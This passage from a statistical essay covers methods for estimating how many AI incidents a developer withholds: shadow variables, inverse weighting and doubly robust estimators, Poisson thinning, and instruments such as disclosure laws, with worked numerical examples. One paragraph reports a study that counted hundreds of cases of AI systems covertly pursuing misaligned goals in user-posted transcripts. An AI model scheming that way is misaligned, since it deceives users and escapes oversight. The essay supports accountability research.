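Even when the reporting rate is identified, its estimate has sampling error. If the 1,000 incidents are a random sample from a longer run of similar ones, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 29% for the reporting rate. This interval would narrow as the register grew.

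Miao and colleagues explain in general terms why two values of Z are enough for two levels of severity. The five unknowns are three probabilities that describe how Z and Y occur together and two disclosure probabilities. The data provide five independent quantities. Three describe Z and Y among disclosed incidents, one describes Z among undisclosed incidents, and one is the overall share disclosed. Without the exclusion restriction, each of the four combinations of Z and Y could have its own disclosure probability, making seven unknowns. Relevance ensures that the equations differ. If the mark were unrelated to severity, both groups would have the same expected numbers of published incidents, and the second equation would repeat the first.

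### Completeness and the number of severity levels

When severity has more than two levels, an association between Z and Y is no longer enough to identify the disclosure probabilities. The general requirement is completeness, which means that Z varies richly enough with Y to separate every possible severity pattern. For variables with finitely many values, Chen and colleagues put the published shares in a table with one row for each value of Z and one column for each level of severity. The disclosure probabilities are identified if the table has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The example meets this condition because 60 × 200 − 100 × 20 = 10,000, which is not zero.

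A table cannot have full column rank if it has fewer rows than columns, so Z needs at least as many values as Y. Suppose the 80 published serious incidents were really of two kinds, 50 serious and 30 grave. Of the 50 serious ones, 40 had a high mark and 10 a low one, and of the 30 grave ones, 20 had a high mark and 10 a low one. With c for the inverse of the disclosure probability of grave incidents, the equations are

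20c + 40a + 100b = 500 and 10c + 10a + 200b = 500.

Two equations cannot fix three unknowns. All of the following registers fit the published data exactly:

| Grave incidents (share disclosed) | Serious incidents (share disclosed) | Minor incidents (share disclosed) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (67%) | 325 (15%) | 630 (48%) |
| 150 (20%) | 250 (20%) | 600 (50%) |
| 360 (8%) | 100 (50%) | 540 (56%) |

The developer in the first row is fairly open about its worst incidents, and the one in the third row conceals almost all of them. Merging the grave and serious incidents into one category doesn't fully solve the problem. The two-level solution would again give a reporting rate of 20%, but the true rate for the merged category would be about 22% in the first row and 17% in the third. The merger breaks the exclusion restriction because the mark still predicts how many of the merged incidents are grave,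 and the developer treats grave incidents differently. The error is small here but could be larger in other cases, so an analyst should choose severity levels that match the distinctions the developer makes when deciding what to publish.

A shadow variable with three values could distinguish the three levels, as could two binary variables if both met the exclusion restriction. Each binary variable would provide two equations, and because both pairs add up to the same total for the register, three of the four could be independent. If completeness fails, the exclusion restriction can still narrow the range of possible reporting rates.

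If severity is a continuous score, Z must be continuous too, and even that is not sufficient, as Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015) point out in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*. Completeness then means that no function g(Y), other than zero, averages zero at every value of Z. If such a function existed, an analyst could multiply each weight 1/π(y) by 1 + g(y) and every identifying equation would still hold, so the analyst could not tell from the data which weights were right. Because severity has infinitely many levels, the analyst cannot check completeness by computing the rank of a finite table. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, notes that completeness can fail even in simple models once either variable is continuous.

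The usual solution is to assume something about how severity varies with Z. Miao and colleagues prove identification when Z is continuous and severity follows

Y = μ(Z) + σ(Z) × ε,

where μ and σ can be any functions and ε is random variation independent of Z, subject to technical conditions that the normal distribution meets. The disclosure curve can then have any shape. This is a real gain over the models without a shadow variable. Without one, two models with normal scores of variance 1 and opposite logistic disclosure curves fitted the same published data. But those two curves can fit the same data only in a group whose average score is exactly 1 under the first model. If Z divides the incidents into groups with different averages, at least one group will show which curve is wrong.

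A categorical Z can also be enough for a continuous score if the analyst specifies both the response model and the distribution of the observed outcomes. *Verifiable identification condition for nonignorable nonresponse data with categorical instrumental variables* (2023) gives a condition for this case that the analyst can check on the observed data. The method excludes mixture models, which may be a serious limitation for AI incidents, because their severity could well be a mixture of many trivial faults and a few disasters.

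### Estimators and what each must get right

In the example, an analyst can solve two equations by hand. Real incidents have many recorded features, and few will share the same combination, so the analyst needs models to pool information across incidents. There are three main estimators.

Inverse probability weighting models the chance of disclosure, π, and gives each disclosed incident a weight of 1/π. The analyst chooses the model's parameters so that the weighted incidents reproduce the register's totals for Z and X. The equation 60a + 100b = 500 is one such requirement. Bücker splits each weight into two parts, one for the observation itself and one for the missing observations it represents. In the example, a published serious incident represents itself and four undisclosed ones. The estimator is reliable only if the disclosure model is correct.

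Outcome regression adjusts the severity of the disclosed incidents to describe the undisclosed ones. The adjustment uses an odds ratio, which is the odds that the developer withholds a serious incident divided by the odds that it withholds a minor one. In the example, these odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the odds ratio is 4. The analyst can find this ratio from Z. If the undisclosed incidents were like the disclosed ones, 42% of them would have a high mark, but in the register 340 of 620, or 55%, do. Counting each disclosed serious incident k times raises the predicted share to (60k + 100)/(80k + 300), which equals 340/620 when k = 4. Among incidents with a high mark, the ratio of serious to minor then changes from 60 to 100 among the disclosed to 240 to 100 among the undisclosed, as in the table. This estimator requires a correct model of how Z and severity are distributed among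 disclosed incidents.

A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It uses three models: one for the odds ratio, one for the chance that the developer discloses a minor incident with features X, and one for Z and severity among disclosed incidents. The estimator is consistent if the odds ratio model and at least one of the other two are correct.

Miao and colleagues tested the three estimators on simulated data with 40% to 45% of the outcomes missing. They counted how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average. With samples of 1,500, the results were:

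| | Both models right | Only the missingness model wrong | Only the outcome model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting | 94% | 36% | 94% | 41% |
| Outcome regression | 93% | 94% | 1% | under 1% |
| Doubly robust | 95% | 95% | 96% | 44% |

When both models were wrong, the doubly robust interval contained the true value 76% of the time in samples of 500 but only 44% of the time in samples of 1,500, because larger samples made the interval narrower without removing the bias.

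The odds ratio model was correct in all of these simulations, and all three estimators depend on it, as do two further doubly robust estimators that Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen developed. The doubly robust estimators therefore give no protection against a mistake about how severity affects disclosure, which is the main uncertainty about AI developers. With two levels of severity and no X, the odds ratio is a single number, so there is no formula to get wrong. With a severity score, analysts often assume that the log odds change linearly with severity. This would be wrong for a developer that publishes trivial incidents freely, holds back moderate ones and publishes the worst. The odds ratio may also differ between incidents that involve third parties and purely internal ones.

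Zhao and Ma's estimator avoids this dependence. The analyst supplies a provisional model of missingness, and the estimate remains consistent even if that model is wrong. In one simulation with 500 observations and a provisional model whose slope had the wrong sign, the 95% intervals still contained the true coefficients about 96% of the time. But the analyst must correctly specify how the outcome depends on Z and X among all incidents, disclosed or not. The fitted outcome model is used to estimate the share of all incidents that are serious. The reporting rate for serious incidents is the share of all incidents that are both serious and disclosed, divided by the share that are serious.

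### What the data can refute

An analyst can check relevance among the published incidents. If the exclusion restriction holds, selection by severity does not change the odds ratio between Z and Y. In the example, this ratio is 6 both among the disclosed incidents and in the reconstructed register.

The data can refute the exclusion restriction but can't confirm it. Disclosure probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so a and b must both be at least 1. Suppose the developer had published the same 80 serious and 300 minor incidents, but 200 of the minor ones had a high mark and 100 a low one. The equations would be 60a + 200b = 500 and 20a + 100b = 500, which give a = −25 and b = 10. Because a is below 1, the exclusion restriction must be false. The two groups are the same size, yet the developer published more incidents of both kinds from the high-mark group, which severity alone cannot explain.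 With real data, the analyst would need a statistical test to rule out chance.

A Z with more values than there are severity levels allows a further check, because the additional equations may be inconsistent with the others. D'Haultfoeuille proves that the data can reject the exclusion restriction only if no solution lies between 0 and 1, so no checks beyond these are possible. He counts this testability as an advantage over the assumption that data are missing at random, which observed data can never refute. Chen and colleagues say that the exclusion restriction is not directly testable. Both claims can be true, because a false restriction can still produce a solution between 0 and 1.

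Suppose that in the original example the developer had seen the alarm marks, ignored severity, and disclosed 32% of the high alarms and 44% of the low ones. The data would then be missing at random, given the marks. About 37.5% of the high alarms and 9% of the low alarms would be serious, which makes about 233 serious incidents and a reporting rate of 34%. Every published count would be the same as before, so the shadow variable method would still give 20%. This is the same disagreement as the one over the parent's report.

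Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen offer statistical tests that can detect a badly wrong model of the outcome or of missingness, but those tests assume the exclusion restriction, so they cannot check it. There is also no established way to find a valid shadow variable from the data. *Instrument, Variable and Model Selection with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2025) observes that in most applications the analyst is not given one and has to search for it. The search methods need their own assumptions, and one of them, according to Bücker, cannot distinguish a useful shadow variable from one that meets the exclusion restriction only because it is irrelevant. For AI incidents, the case for the restriction has to come from knowledge of what the people who decide on disclosure see and care about.

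## When undisclosed incidents leave no record

Each of the two equations for the alarm marks had 500 on its right-hand side. The regulator took those totals from its register, and an outsider without a register would not have them. Miao and colleagues require a shadow variable to be "fully observed", so the analyst needs its value for the incidents that the developer withheld as well as for those it published.

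Totals from an outside source can replace the individual records, as in the survey method that Lesage, Haziza and D'Haultfœuille (2018) examine in *A cautionary tale on instrumental calibration*. But those totals require a count of the population, and nobody has taken a census of AI incidents.

### Missing details and missing incidents

Shadow variable methods deal with missing details, as when outsiders know that an incident happened but not how severe it was. They do not deal with incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. The Connecticut pupils without a teacher's report still had a report from a parent. In the customer-service data that Chen and colleagues use, a customer who leaves no rating still leaves a transcript of the conversation, from which a language model can roughly estimate satisfaction.

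Most undisclosed AI incidents today leave no record that outsiders can see. Before Reuters reported the German wiki incident, no public list had an entry for it, not even one with the severity left blank. From 2027, California's yearly reports may reveal that some undisclosed incidents happened without giving all their details, but most of the incidents of 2026 seem to fall outside the state's reporting duty.

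There is also direct evidence that public databases miss some incidents entirely. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched conversations that users had posted on X for cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. They analysed more than 183,420 transcripts and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. They argue that news-based databases tend to miss such technical cases. Not all of the 698 would count as serious, since the definition includes misaligned behaviour that was not covert. The search could also find only behaviour that users noticed and posted, so it is a poor guide to what happens inside a developer's own systems.

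Insurers also lack a full list of AI incidents, though they have a financial reason to want one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers build a shared incident database from public and policyholder data, and that governments require disclosure of severe AI incidents.

The developer's own files are the closest thing to a list, but they contain only the incidents it detected. In the first example, an analyst with access to those files could at best learn that the developer disclosed 40% of the serious incidents it detected, not that its reporting rate was 30%.

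### The example without the 620 silent entries

Suppose the regulator's register disappears. Outsiders still have the 380 published incidents with their alarm marks: 60 serious and 100 minor ones with a high mark, and 20 serious and 200 minor ones with a low mark. As before, a is the number of serious incidents that each published one stands for, and b is the same number for minor incidents. Write H and L for the unknown totals of high-mark and low-mark incidents. The equations become

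60a + 100b = H and
20a + 200b = L.

There are now two equations for four unknowns. Any values of a and b from 1 upwards will fit, because H and L can take whatever values the equations require. If a and b are both 1, the developer has published everything, and its systems caused 380 incidents. If a is 100 and b is 1, it has published 1% of its serious incidents and concealed the other 7,920. The reporting rate for serious incidents could not be lower than 11.4% when outsiders knew that there were 1,000 incidents in total, but without that total it can be any positive number up to 100%.

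A little knowledge about the two groups restores part of the answer. Suppose the regulator had set the tool's threshold so that half of all incidents would get a high mark, and has made this setting public but not the number of incidents. Then H equals L, and

60a + 100b = 20a + 200b,

so 40a = 100b and a/b = 2.5. The developer discloses minor incidents 2.5 times as often as serious ones, but the equation does not fix either rate:

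| Share of minor incidents disclosed | Reporting rate for serious incidents | Serious incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 200 | 500 |
| 50% | 20% | 400 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 4% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 20,000 | 50,000 |

The ratio still shows that the developer reported at most 40% of its serious incidents, because it cannot have disclosed more than 100% of its minor ones. That would refute a claim to have published every serious incident. The proportion of serious incidents is 40% in every row, so the analyst also learns how severe the incidents were on average, but not how many there were.

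These conclusions depend heavily on the two groups being the same size. If there were 10% more high-mark than low-mark incidents, the ratio would be 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if there were 10% fewer, it would be 1.9. With about 27% fewer, it would be 1, and severity would appear to have no effect on disclosure.

### Why counts reveal only a product

The same problem affects any attempt to estimate a reporting rate from the number of disclosures alone. Suppose serious incidents occur independently at an average of λ a year, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The developer discloses each one with probability π, independently of the others. To find the probability of exactly k disclosures, add up the ways in which n incidents could have led to k disclosures:

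If the number of incidents n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each incident is reported independently with probability π, then the probability of observing k reports is Σ [e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × π^k (1 − π)^(n−k), summed over n = k, k + 1, and so on.

The two n! terms cancel. The terms that involve n − k add up to e^((1−π)λ), which leaves

e^(−πλ) (πλ)^k / k!.

This is a Poisson distribution with average πλ, and λ and π appear in it only as a product. A developer with 400 serious incidents a year and a reporting rate of 20% would disclose 80 a year on average, as would one with 800 incidents and a rate of 10%. The yearly counts would have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of additional years would distinguish the two. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) derive the same result for disease counts in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting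 in Count Data*. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) note in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* that one cannot tell a rare condition from an underreported one without further assumptions.

One might hope to separate the two factors by finding different causes for each. Suppose that only usage affects the number of incidents, and only disclosure rules affect the reporting rate. Observers count the following disclosures:

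| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Low usage | 40 | 60 |
| High usage | 80 | 120 |

These counts fit 200 incidents at low usage and 400 at high usage, with reporting rates of 20% under the old rules and 30% under the new. Incident numbers of 400 and 800, with rates of 10% and 15%, fit equally well. In general, multiplying every incident number by a constant c and dividing every reporting rate by c leaves the expected counts unchanged. The counts still show that higher usage doubles the number of incidents and that the new rules raise the reporting rate by half. Because the new rate cannot exceed 100%, the old one cannot have been above 67%.

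Trends are hard to estimate for the same reason. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their study as in the first, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If the chance that a user posts an incident also rose 1.7-fold, incidents themselves became about 2.9 times as frequent. This comparison makes it less likely that growing attention explains the whole increase, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many incidents users never posted.

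Even these relative findings require the analyst to know which variable belongs to which factor. In simulations, Stoner and colleagues swapped the two variables, so that the model treated the cause of the events as a cause of reporting and vice versa. Its estimates of the true counts were then worse than those of a model with neither variable. They suggest leaving out a variable whose role is in serious doubt. Usage may be such a variable for AI incidents, because a widely used model has more opportunities to fail and more people watching it.

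A common way to separate the factors is to choose a formula for each. In the Poisson-logit model, the expected number of incidents is an exponential function of its predictors, and the reporting probability follows a logistic curve. Papadopoulos and Santos Silva (2012), in *Identification issues in some double-index models for non-negative data*, point out a subtle identification problem in models that multiply these two functions. If the odds of disclosure are o, the probability is o/(1 + o), and

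λ × o/(1 + o) = (λo) × 1/(1 + o).

The right-hand side is another model of the same type, with λo incidents and a reporting rate of 1/(1 + o). If the same predictors appear in both factors, the two models fit any set of counts equally well. In this illustration, the predictor is how autonomously a developer's agents work:

| Autonomy | First model: incidents and reporting rate | Second model: incidents and reporting rate | Expected disclosures |
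|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 at 50% | 200 at 50% | 100 |
| Medium | 400 at 20% | 100 at 80% | 80 |
| High | 800 at 6% | 50 at 94% | 47 |

In the first model, autonomy makes incidents more frequent and the developer less likely to disclose them, while in the second it has the opposite effects. The analyst could rule out one model by knowing whether autonomy makes disclosure more or less likely, or by having a variable that affects disclosure but not the number of incidents. The estimated level of the reporting rate would still depend on the assumption that the curve is logistic.

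### What other fields add to fix the level

Researchers who study under-reported diseases and injuries face the same problem and solve it with information from outside the counts. One source is a group whose reports are known to be complete. Suppose one AI developer publishes every serious incident, at a rate of 4 per million hours of agent use, and another publishes 0.8 per million hours. If both developers' systems have serious incidents equally often, the second developer reports 20% of its incidents. In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding complete counts reduced uncertainty more than making prior assumptions more precise did. But it is hard to name an AI developer with a complete record, since even one that published every incident it detected would leave out the ones it missed.

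A validated subsample serves the same purpose on a smaller scale. Investigators establish the truth for some cases and use the result to correct the rest. For AI incidents, this would mean an audit. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, checked their method against complete data. They treated injuries in in-patient records as the reported cases and compared their estimates with the withheld injury totals. Their method can separate incidence from reporting "given sufficient expert information", so it still needs outside knowledge.

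Searching for cases directly also leaves some uncertainty. *A Bayesian Spatiotemporal Model to Estimate Disease Burden Using Hospital-Based Active Surveillance* (2026) estimates the frequency of leptospirosis, a bacterial disease, using data from hospitals that actively searched for it. The model also needs prior information about the accuracy of the diagnostic tests. In one version, an average hospital had an estimated 20% probability of capturing a case, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%. For the same number of captured cases, there would be 3.6 times as many true cases if the probability were 10% as there would be if it were 36%.

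Stoner and colleagues had no complete counts for their main application, tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014, and used an informative prior instead. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in those three years. The researchers used these figures to centre the prior on a reporting rate of about 88%, but made it wider than the estimates implied, with 95% of its probability between roughly 70% and 96%.

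Regions where few patients started treatment within a day had about two-thirds the reporting probability of regions where nearly all did, an estimate based largely on differences between regional counts. The model also suggested that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year, but that figure depends mainly on the prior. In the simulations, the model gave reliable intervals unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth.

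No organisation has produced a comparable estimate for AI incidents. An analyst who believed that the developer reported between 10% and 50% of its incidents would estimate from the 80 it published that there had been 160 to 800 in total. Another who believed the rate was between 60% and 90% would estimate 89 to 133, and further disclosures would not settle their disagreement.

The remaining option is to model how events follow one another. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, study infectious diseases, where this week's cases cause some of next week's. Let φ be the average number of new cases that each case causes in the next period. Under-reporting weakens the correlation between successive reported counts and changes their variance relative to their average. If each true count follows a Poisson distribution given the previous true count, an analyst can calculate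 both φ and the reporting probability from the average, variance and correlation of the reported counts. An analyst cannot do this with Stoner's model because it does not link one period's cases to the next period's.

The estimated reporting probability can depend on very small differences in variance. Suppose reported cases average 80 a month. With a reporting probability of 20% and φ = 0.5, the variance is about 85 and the correlation between successive months is 0.125. With complete reporting and φ = 0.125, the correlation is the same and the variance is about 81. An analyst would need thousands of months of data to detect that difference. Slater and Bebeziqi also note that the reporting probability may no longer be identifiable if the model uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation, instead of a Poisson.

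AI incidents fit this approach badly. Several incidents may share a cause, such as a flaw in a new model, but there is no general reason to think one serious incident causes the next, as an infection does. The approach also assumes that each case is reported independently of the others. OpenAI published six incidents on one day, and such batches would increase the variance by far more than the few per cent on which the calculation depends.

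### A study that settles for relative rates

Some questions need only a ratio, such as which groups of women suffer more violence from their partners. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) studies this question. Doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of cases by one estimate, and the share varies between racial groups, so comparing diagnoses can be misleading. The study used two sets of US emergency department records, one covering 293,297 visits to a hospital in the Boston area and the other 33.1 million visits nationwide in 2019, and restricted both to women aged 18 or over.

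Their method models the chance of a diagnosis as a product:

P(diagnosis | symptoms, group) = P(violence | symptoms) × P(diagnosis | violence, group).

This requires three assumptions:

1. Every diagnosis of violence is correct.
2. Within a group, doctors are equally likely to diagnose every true case, whatever the symptoms.
3. Women with the same symptoms are equally likely to be victims, whichever group they belong to.

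In an invented example, doctors in group A diagnose violence in 4% of visits with a certain injury and 1% of visits without it. In group B, the figures are 2% and 0.5%. Under the third assumption, the injury indicates the same chance of violence in both groups, so doctors must be twice as likely to recognise violence in group A. Within each group, a diagnosis is four times as likely with the injury as without it, so under the second assumption, violence is too.

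Suppose that 30% of visits in group A and 60% in group B involve the injury. Doctors diagnose violence in 1.9% of group A's visits and 1.4% of group B's, so violence appears more common in group A. If each visit with the injury gets a weight of 4 and every other visit a weight of 1, the average weight is 1.9 in group A and 2.8 in group B, so violence is about 1.5 times as common in group B. The true rates remain unknown, because doubling the chance of violence and halving the chance of diagnosis in both groups would leave all these figures unchanged.

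Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, violence was 2.44 times as common as among other patients in the national data and 2.65 times as common in the Boston data. White patients had 0.82 times the rate of non-white patients nationally, and legally unmarried patients in Boston had 1.48 times the rate of other patients there. The estimated rate also fell as income rose, which matches earlier research, whereas uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent trend.

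Shanmugam and colleagues give a standard deviation with each ratio (0.07 for the national Medicaid figure), but it measures only how much the estimate varied across five random splits of the data. An error in the assumptions could matter more. Some errors can be detected, because if a model without the product structure predicts diagnoses better, at least one assumption is false. The researchers also prove that their method understates a disparity if the same symptoms indicate violence more often, by a constant factor, in the group where violence is more common.

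For AI incidents, the groups could be developers and the symptoms could be features of logged agent sessions. The method would then estimate how much more often one developer discloses serious incidents than another. The second assumption would fail if a developer preferred to publish certain kinds of incidents. The third would require the same log features to indicate the same risk at both developers, which is doubtful if their models and logging systems differ. The analyst would also need a list of sessions from both developers, whether disclosed or not. The hospital study had such a list because its records included every visit, whether or not a doctor had diagnosed violence.

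### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem positive-unlabelled learning. Some positive examples are labelled, and everything else is an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. A developer that published only serious incidents would create data of this kind if outsiders also had a list of its other incidents.

In the running example, even with the register restored, its 500 high and 500 low marks would not be enough to determine the reporting rate if the developer had published only the 80 serious incidents. The shadow variable equations need published minor incidents to scale up, and there would be none. The register would still give a bound. If a is the number of serious incidents per published one, then 60a serious incidents have a high mark. This cannot exceed 500, so a is at most 8.3 and the reporting rate for serious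 incidents is at least 12%. Whatever that rate is, serious incidents are still three times as common among high marks as among low ones.

Many positive-unlabelled methods recover the level of the reporting rate by assuming that some combination of features occurs only in positive examples. If logs showed 50 sessions in which an agent had certainly wiped a customer's database, and the developer had published 10 of them, its reporting rate for those incidents would be 20%. Shanmugam and colleagues reject this assumption in medicine because symptoms rarely identify one condition with certainty. The assumption is more plausible for software logs, which can record exactly what an agent did. But the analyst can apply the 20% to all serious incidents only by assuming that the developer is equally likely to disclose every kind. A customer whose database has disappeared will probably notice and complain,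 so the developer has more reason to publish that incident than one that only its own staff could discover.

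## Instruments for disclosure: variables that change reporting but not incidents

Researchers can use an instrument to compare disclosure policies for the same kinds of incident, whereas a shadow variable lets them compare different kinds of incident under one policy. Suppose a developer discloses few serious incidents in a year when disclosure is voluntary and many more in a year when the law requires it. If its systems caused the same number of serious incidents in both years, the increase in disclosures is the least it could have withheld in the voluntary year.

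Write W for the instrument, with W = 0 under voluntary disclosure and W = 1 under the law. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, set two conditions:

1. P(Y = y | W, X) = P(Y = y | X). Among incidents with the same recorded features, the share of serious ones is the same at every value of W. This is the exclusion restriction.
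2. P(R = 1 | W, X) differs between values of W. This is relevance.

The exclusion restriction applies to all incidents, disclosed or not. Among disclosed incidents, W and severity will often be related, because a law that leads a developer to disclose more serious incidents changes the mix of incidents it publishes.

| | Shadow variable, Z | Instrument, W |
|---|---|---|
| What it must predict | How severe an incident is | Whether the developer discloses it |
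| What it must not touch | The disclosure choice, once severity and X are fixed | The number and severity of incidents, once X is fixed |
| What it delivers | A single reporting rate, if Z varies richly enough with severity | A range for the reporting rate, or a single value under a further assumption |

Sun and colleagues explain why an instrument alone gives only a range. With two levels of severity and two values of W, there are six unknowns: the share of incidents with W = 1, the share that are serious, and a disclosure probability for each of the four combinations of W and severity. The data provide only five independent quantities, which matched the number of unknowns with a binary shadow variable.

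### Instruments in HIV surveys

Survey researchers have used instruments to estimate how common HIV is when many people refuse a test. In *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Little, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Troxel, 2019), Tchetgen Tchetgen describes a study of men in Zambia. Interviewers visited 7,164 households and obtained 5,145 specimens. Some interviewers persuaded more people to take the test than others, but an interviewer's age or experience can't affect whether someone already has HIV. Among the men who took the test, 12.2% were positive. Using interviewer characteristics as the instrument raised the estimate to 21.1% (95% interval 16.2% to 25.9%).

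The interviewers in Zambia went to households at random. Tchetgen Tchetgen warns that the exclusion restriction could fail if managers sent their best interviewers to areas where people often refused and HIV was also more common. A regulator that applied its strictest reporting rules to the developers most prone to incidents would create the same problem.

Researchers sometimes have to work without randomisation. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) uses interviewer identity and a 50-rand food voucher as instruments. Fieldworkers in rural South Africa handed out the voucher in the last ten weeks of a 2010 survey. Of the women who received one, 58% agreed to an HIV test, compared with 42% of the others. The estimated share of women with HIV was 28% when the researchers filled in the missing results from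 recorded characteristics, and 37% when they used both instruments.

Managers had introduced the voucher in response to low participation, not to HIV itself. The voucher alone gave an estimate of 39%, and interviewer identity alone gave 37%. This agreement makes a gross failure of either exclusion restriction less likely. But both estimates assume a formula for how the unrecorded causes of refusal and of infection are related. Without any such assumption, the worst-case range was 12% to 68%.

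### A strict year in the running example

In the running example, the developer disclosed 80 serious and 300 minor incidents out of 1,000. Suppose a strict disclosure law then takes effect. In the following year, the developer's systems cause another 1,000 incidents with the same mix of severity, and the developer discloses 320 serious and 540 minor ones. These numbers are again illustrative.

| | Voluntary year | Strict year |
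|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious, disclosed | 80 | 320 |
| Minor, disclosed | 300 | 540 |
| Undisclosed | 620 | 140 |
| Possible share of serious incidents | 8% to 70% | 32% to 46% |

The last row comes from the worst-case calculation, which counts either none or all of the undisclosed incidents as serious. Under the exclusion restriction, the true share is the same in both years, so it must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 32% and 46%. Each year therefore had between 320 and 460 serious incidents, and the voluntary reporting rate was between 17.4% (80/460) and 25% (80/320). With the voluntary year's data alone, the rate could be anywhere from 11.4% to 100%.

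In general, let q(w) be the share of incidents that are both serious and disclosed when W = w, and m(w) the share that are undisclosed. Then

the largest q(w) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ the smallest q(w) + m(w).

Manski calls this an intersection bound and illustrates it with three doctors whose patients are assumed to have the same chance of survival. The data for each doctor put that chance between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. Only values from 0.5 to 0.6 lie in all three ranges. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, doesn't affect the answer because the other two already rule out every value outside it. In the running example, the strict year's range lies within the voluntary year's, so the voluntary year doesn't narrow the range and contributes only the 80 disclosures whose reporting rate the analyst wants to know.

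The data can refute the exclusion restriction if the ranges do not overlap. If the developer had disclosed 720 serious incidents in the strict year, at least 72% of that year's incidents would have been serious, but the upper bound from the voluntary year is 70%. If the restriction holds, the same data can show whether severity affects disclosure. Serious incidents made up 21% of disclosures in the voluntary year and 37% in the strict year. If the developer had ignored severity when disclosing incidents in both years, these shares would have been equal, apart from chance.

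Each limit has sampling error, so taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit tends to make the range too narrow. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) found in *Intersection Bounds* that simple estimates of such ranges routinely understate their width, and they provide a correction. Splitting the record into many short periods and intersecting all their ranges would make the problem worse.

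An outsider without a register can still calculate the upper limit on the voluntary year's reporting rate. The developer published 320 serious incidents in the strict year, so at least that many occurred. If the same number occurred in the voluntary year, that year's reporting rate was at most 80/320, or 25%. The outsider can't calculate the lower limit, because that requires a maximum for the number of serious incidents, which they don't have without a register.

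This limit holds if the strict year had no more serious incidents than the voluntary year. A constant share of serious incidents is no longer enough. The limit is still informative, because a developer that claimed to have published most of its serious incidents in the voluntary year would have to explain where the other 240 came from.

### What a single value requires

The range shrinks toward a single value if the developer discloses nearly everything at some value of W. The range for the share of serious incidents is never wider than the share of incidents left undisclosed in the most complete period. If the developer had disclosed 396 serious and 584 minor incidents under the strict law, only 20 would have remained undisclosed, and the voluntary reporting rate would have been between 19.2% and 20.2%. Economists call the limiting case identification at infinity, because in many models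 disclosure becomes certain only as the instrument grows without limit. A disclosure law for AI is unlikely to achieve nearly full disclosure, since a developer can't publish incidents it has not detected.

The alternative is a no-interaction condition, which restricts how the instrument and severity jointly affect disclosure. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth assume the selection bias is the same at every value of W. On the simplest scale, this means the percentage of incidents that are serious differs between disclosed and undisclosed incidents by the same number of points in both years. Sun and colleagues show that the rate is also identified if the law multiplies the odds of disclosure by the same factor for serious and minor incidents.

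*A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the instrument changes the chance of non-disclosure by the same factor for every kind of incident. The law brought out 480 additional incidents, of which 240 were serious. If the law cut withheld serious and minor incidents in the same proportion, the incidents it brought out were representative of those the developer had been withholding. Half of the 620 undisclosed incidents in the voluntary year, or 310, would then be serious. Adding the 80 serious incidents the developer disclosed that year gives a total of 390 and a reporting rate of 20.5%.

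The example assumes 400 serious incidents a year and a true voluntary rate of 20%. None of the three conditions holds exactly, and the table shows how close each one comes. The last column replaces the strict law with a weak one, under which the developer discloses only 100 serious and 330 minor incidents.

| What is assumed to be constant | Voluntary rate, estimated from the strict law | Voluntary rate, estimated from the weak law |
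|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share of serious incidents between disclosed and undisclosed (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth) | 19.1% | 16.5% |
| Factor by which the law multiplies the odds of disclosure (Sun and colleagues) | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Factor by which the law cuts the chance of non-disclosure (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.5% | 24.4% |
| None, so only a range | 17.4% to 25% | 11.9% to 80% |

The choice of condition matters little when the instrument is strong, because the range is already narrow, but it largely determines the estimate when the instrument is weak. Each of the three conditions fits the two years of data perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose among them. A third level of strictness would provide a check, because it would add two observed numbers and only one unknown to each model.

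Zhang and colleagues defend their condition for an HIV survey in Botswana by arguing that an interviewer's manner and a person's own risk factors affect refusal through separate mechanisms. This argument is harder to make for a disclosure law. If a law sets large fines for concealing serious incidents and small fines for concealing minor ones, it is designed to affect the reporting of the two differently.

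### Candidate instruments for AI incidents

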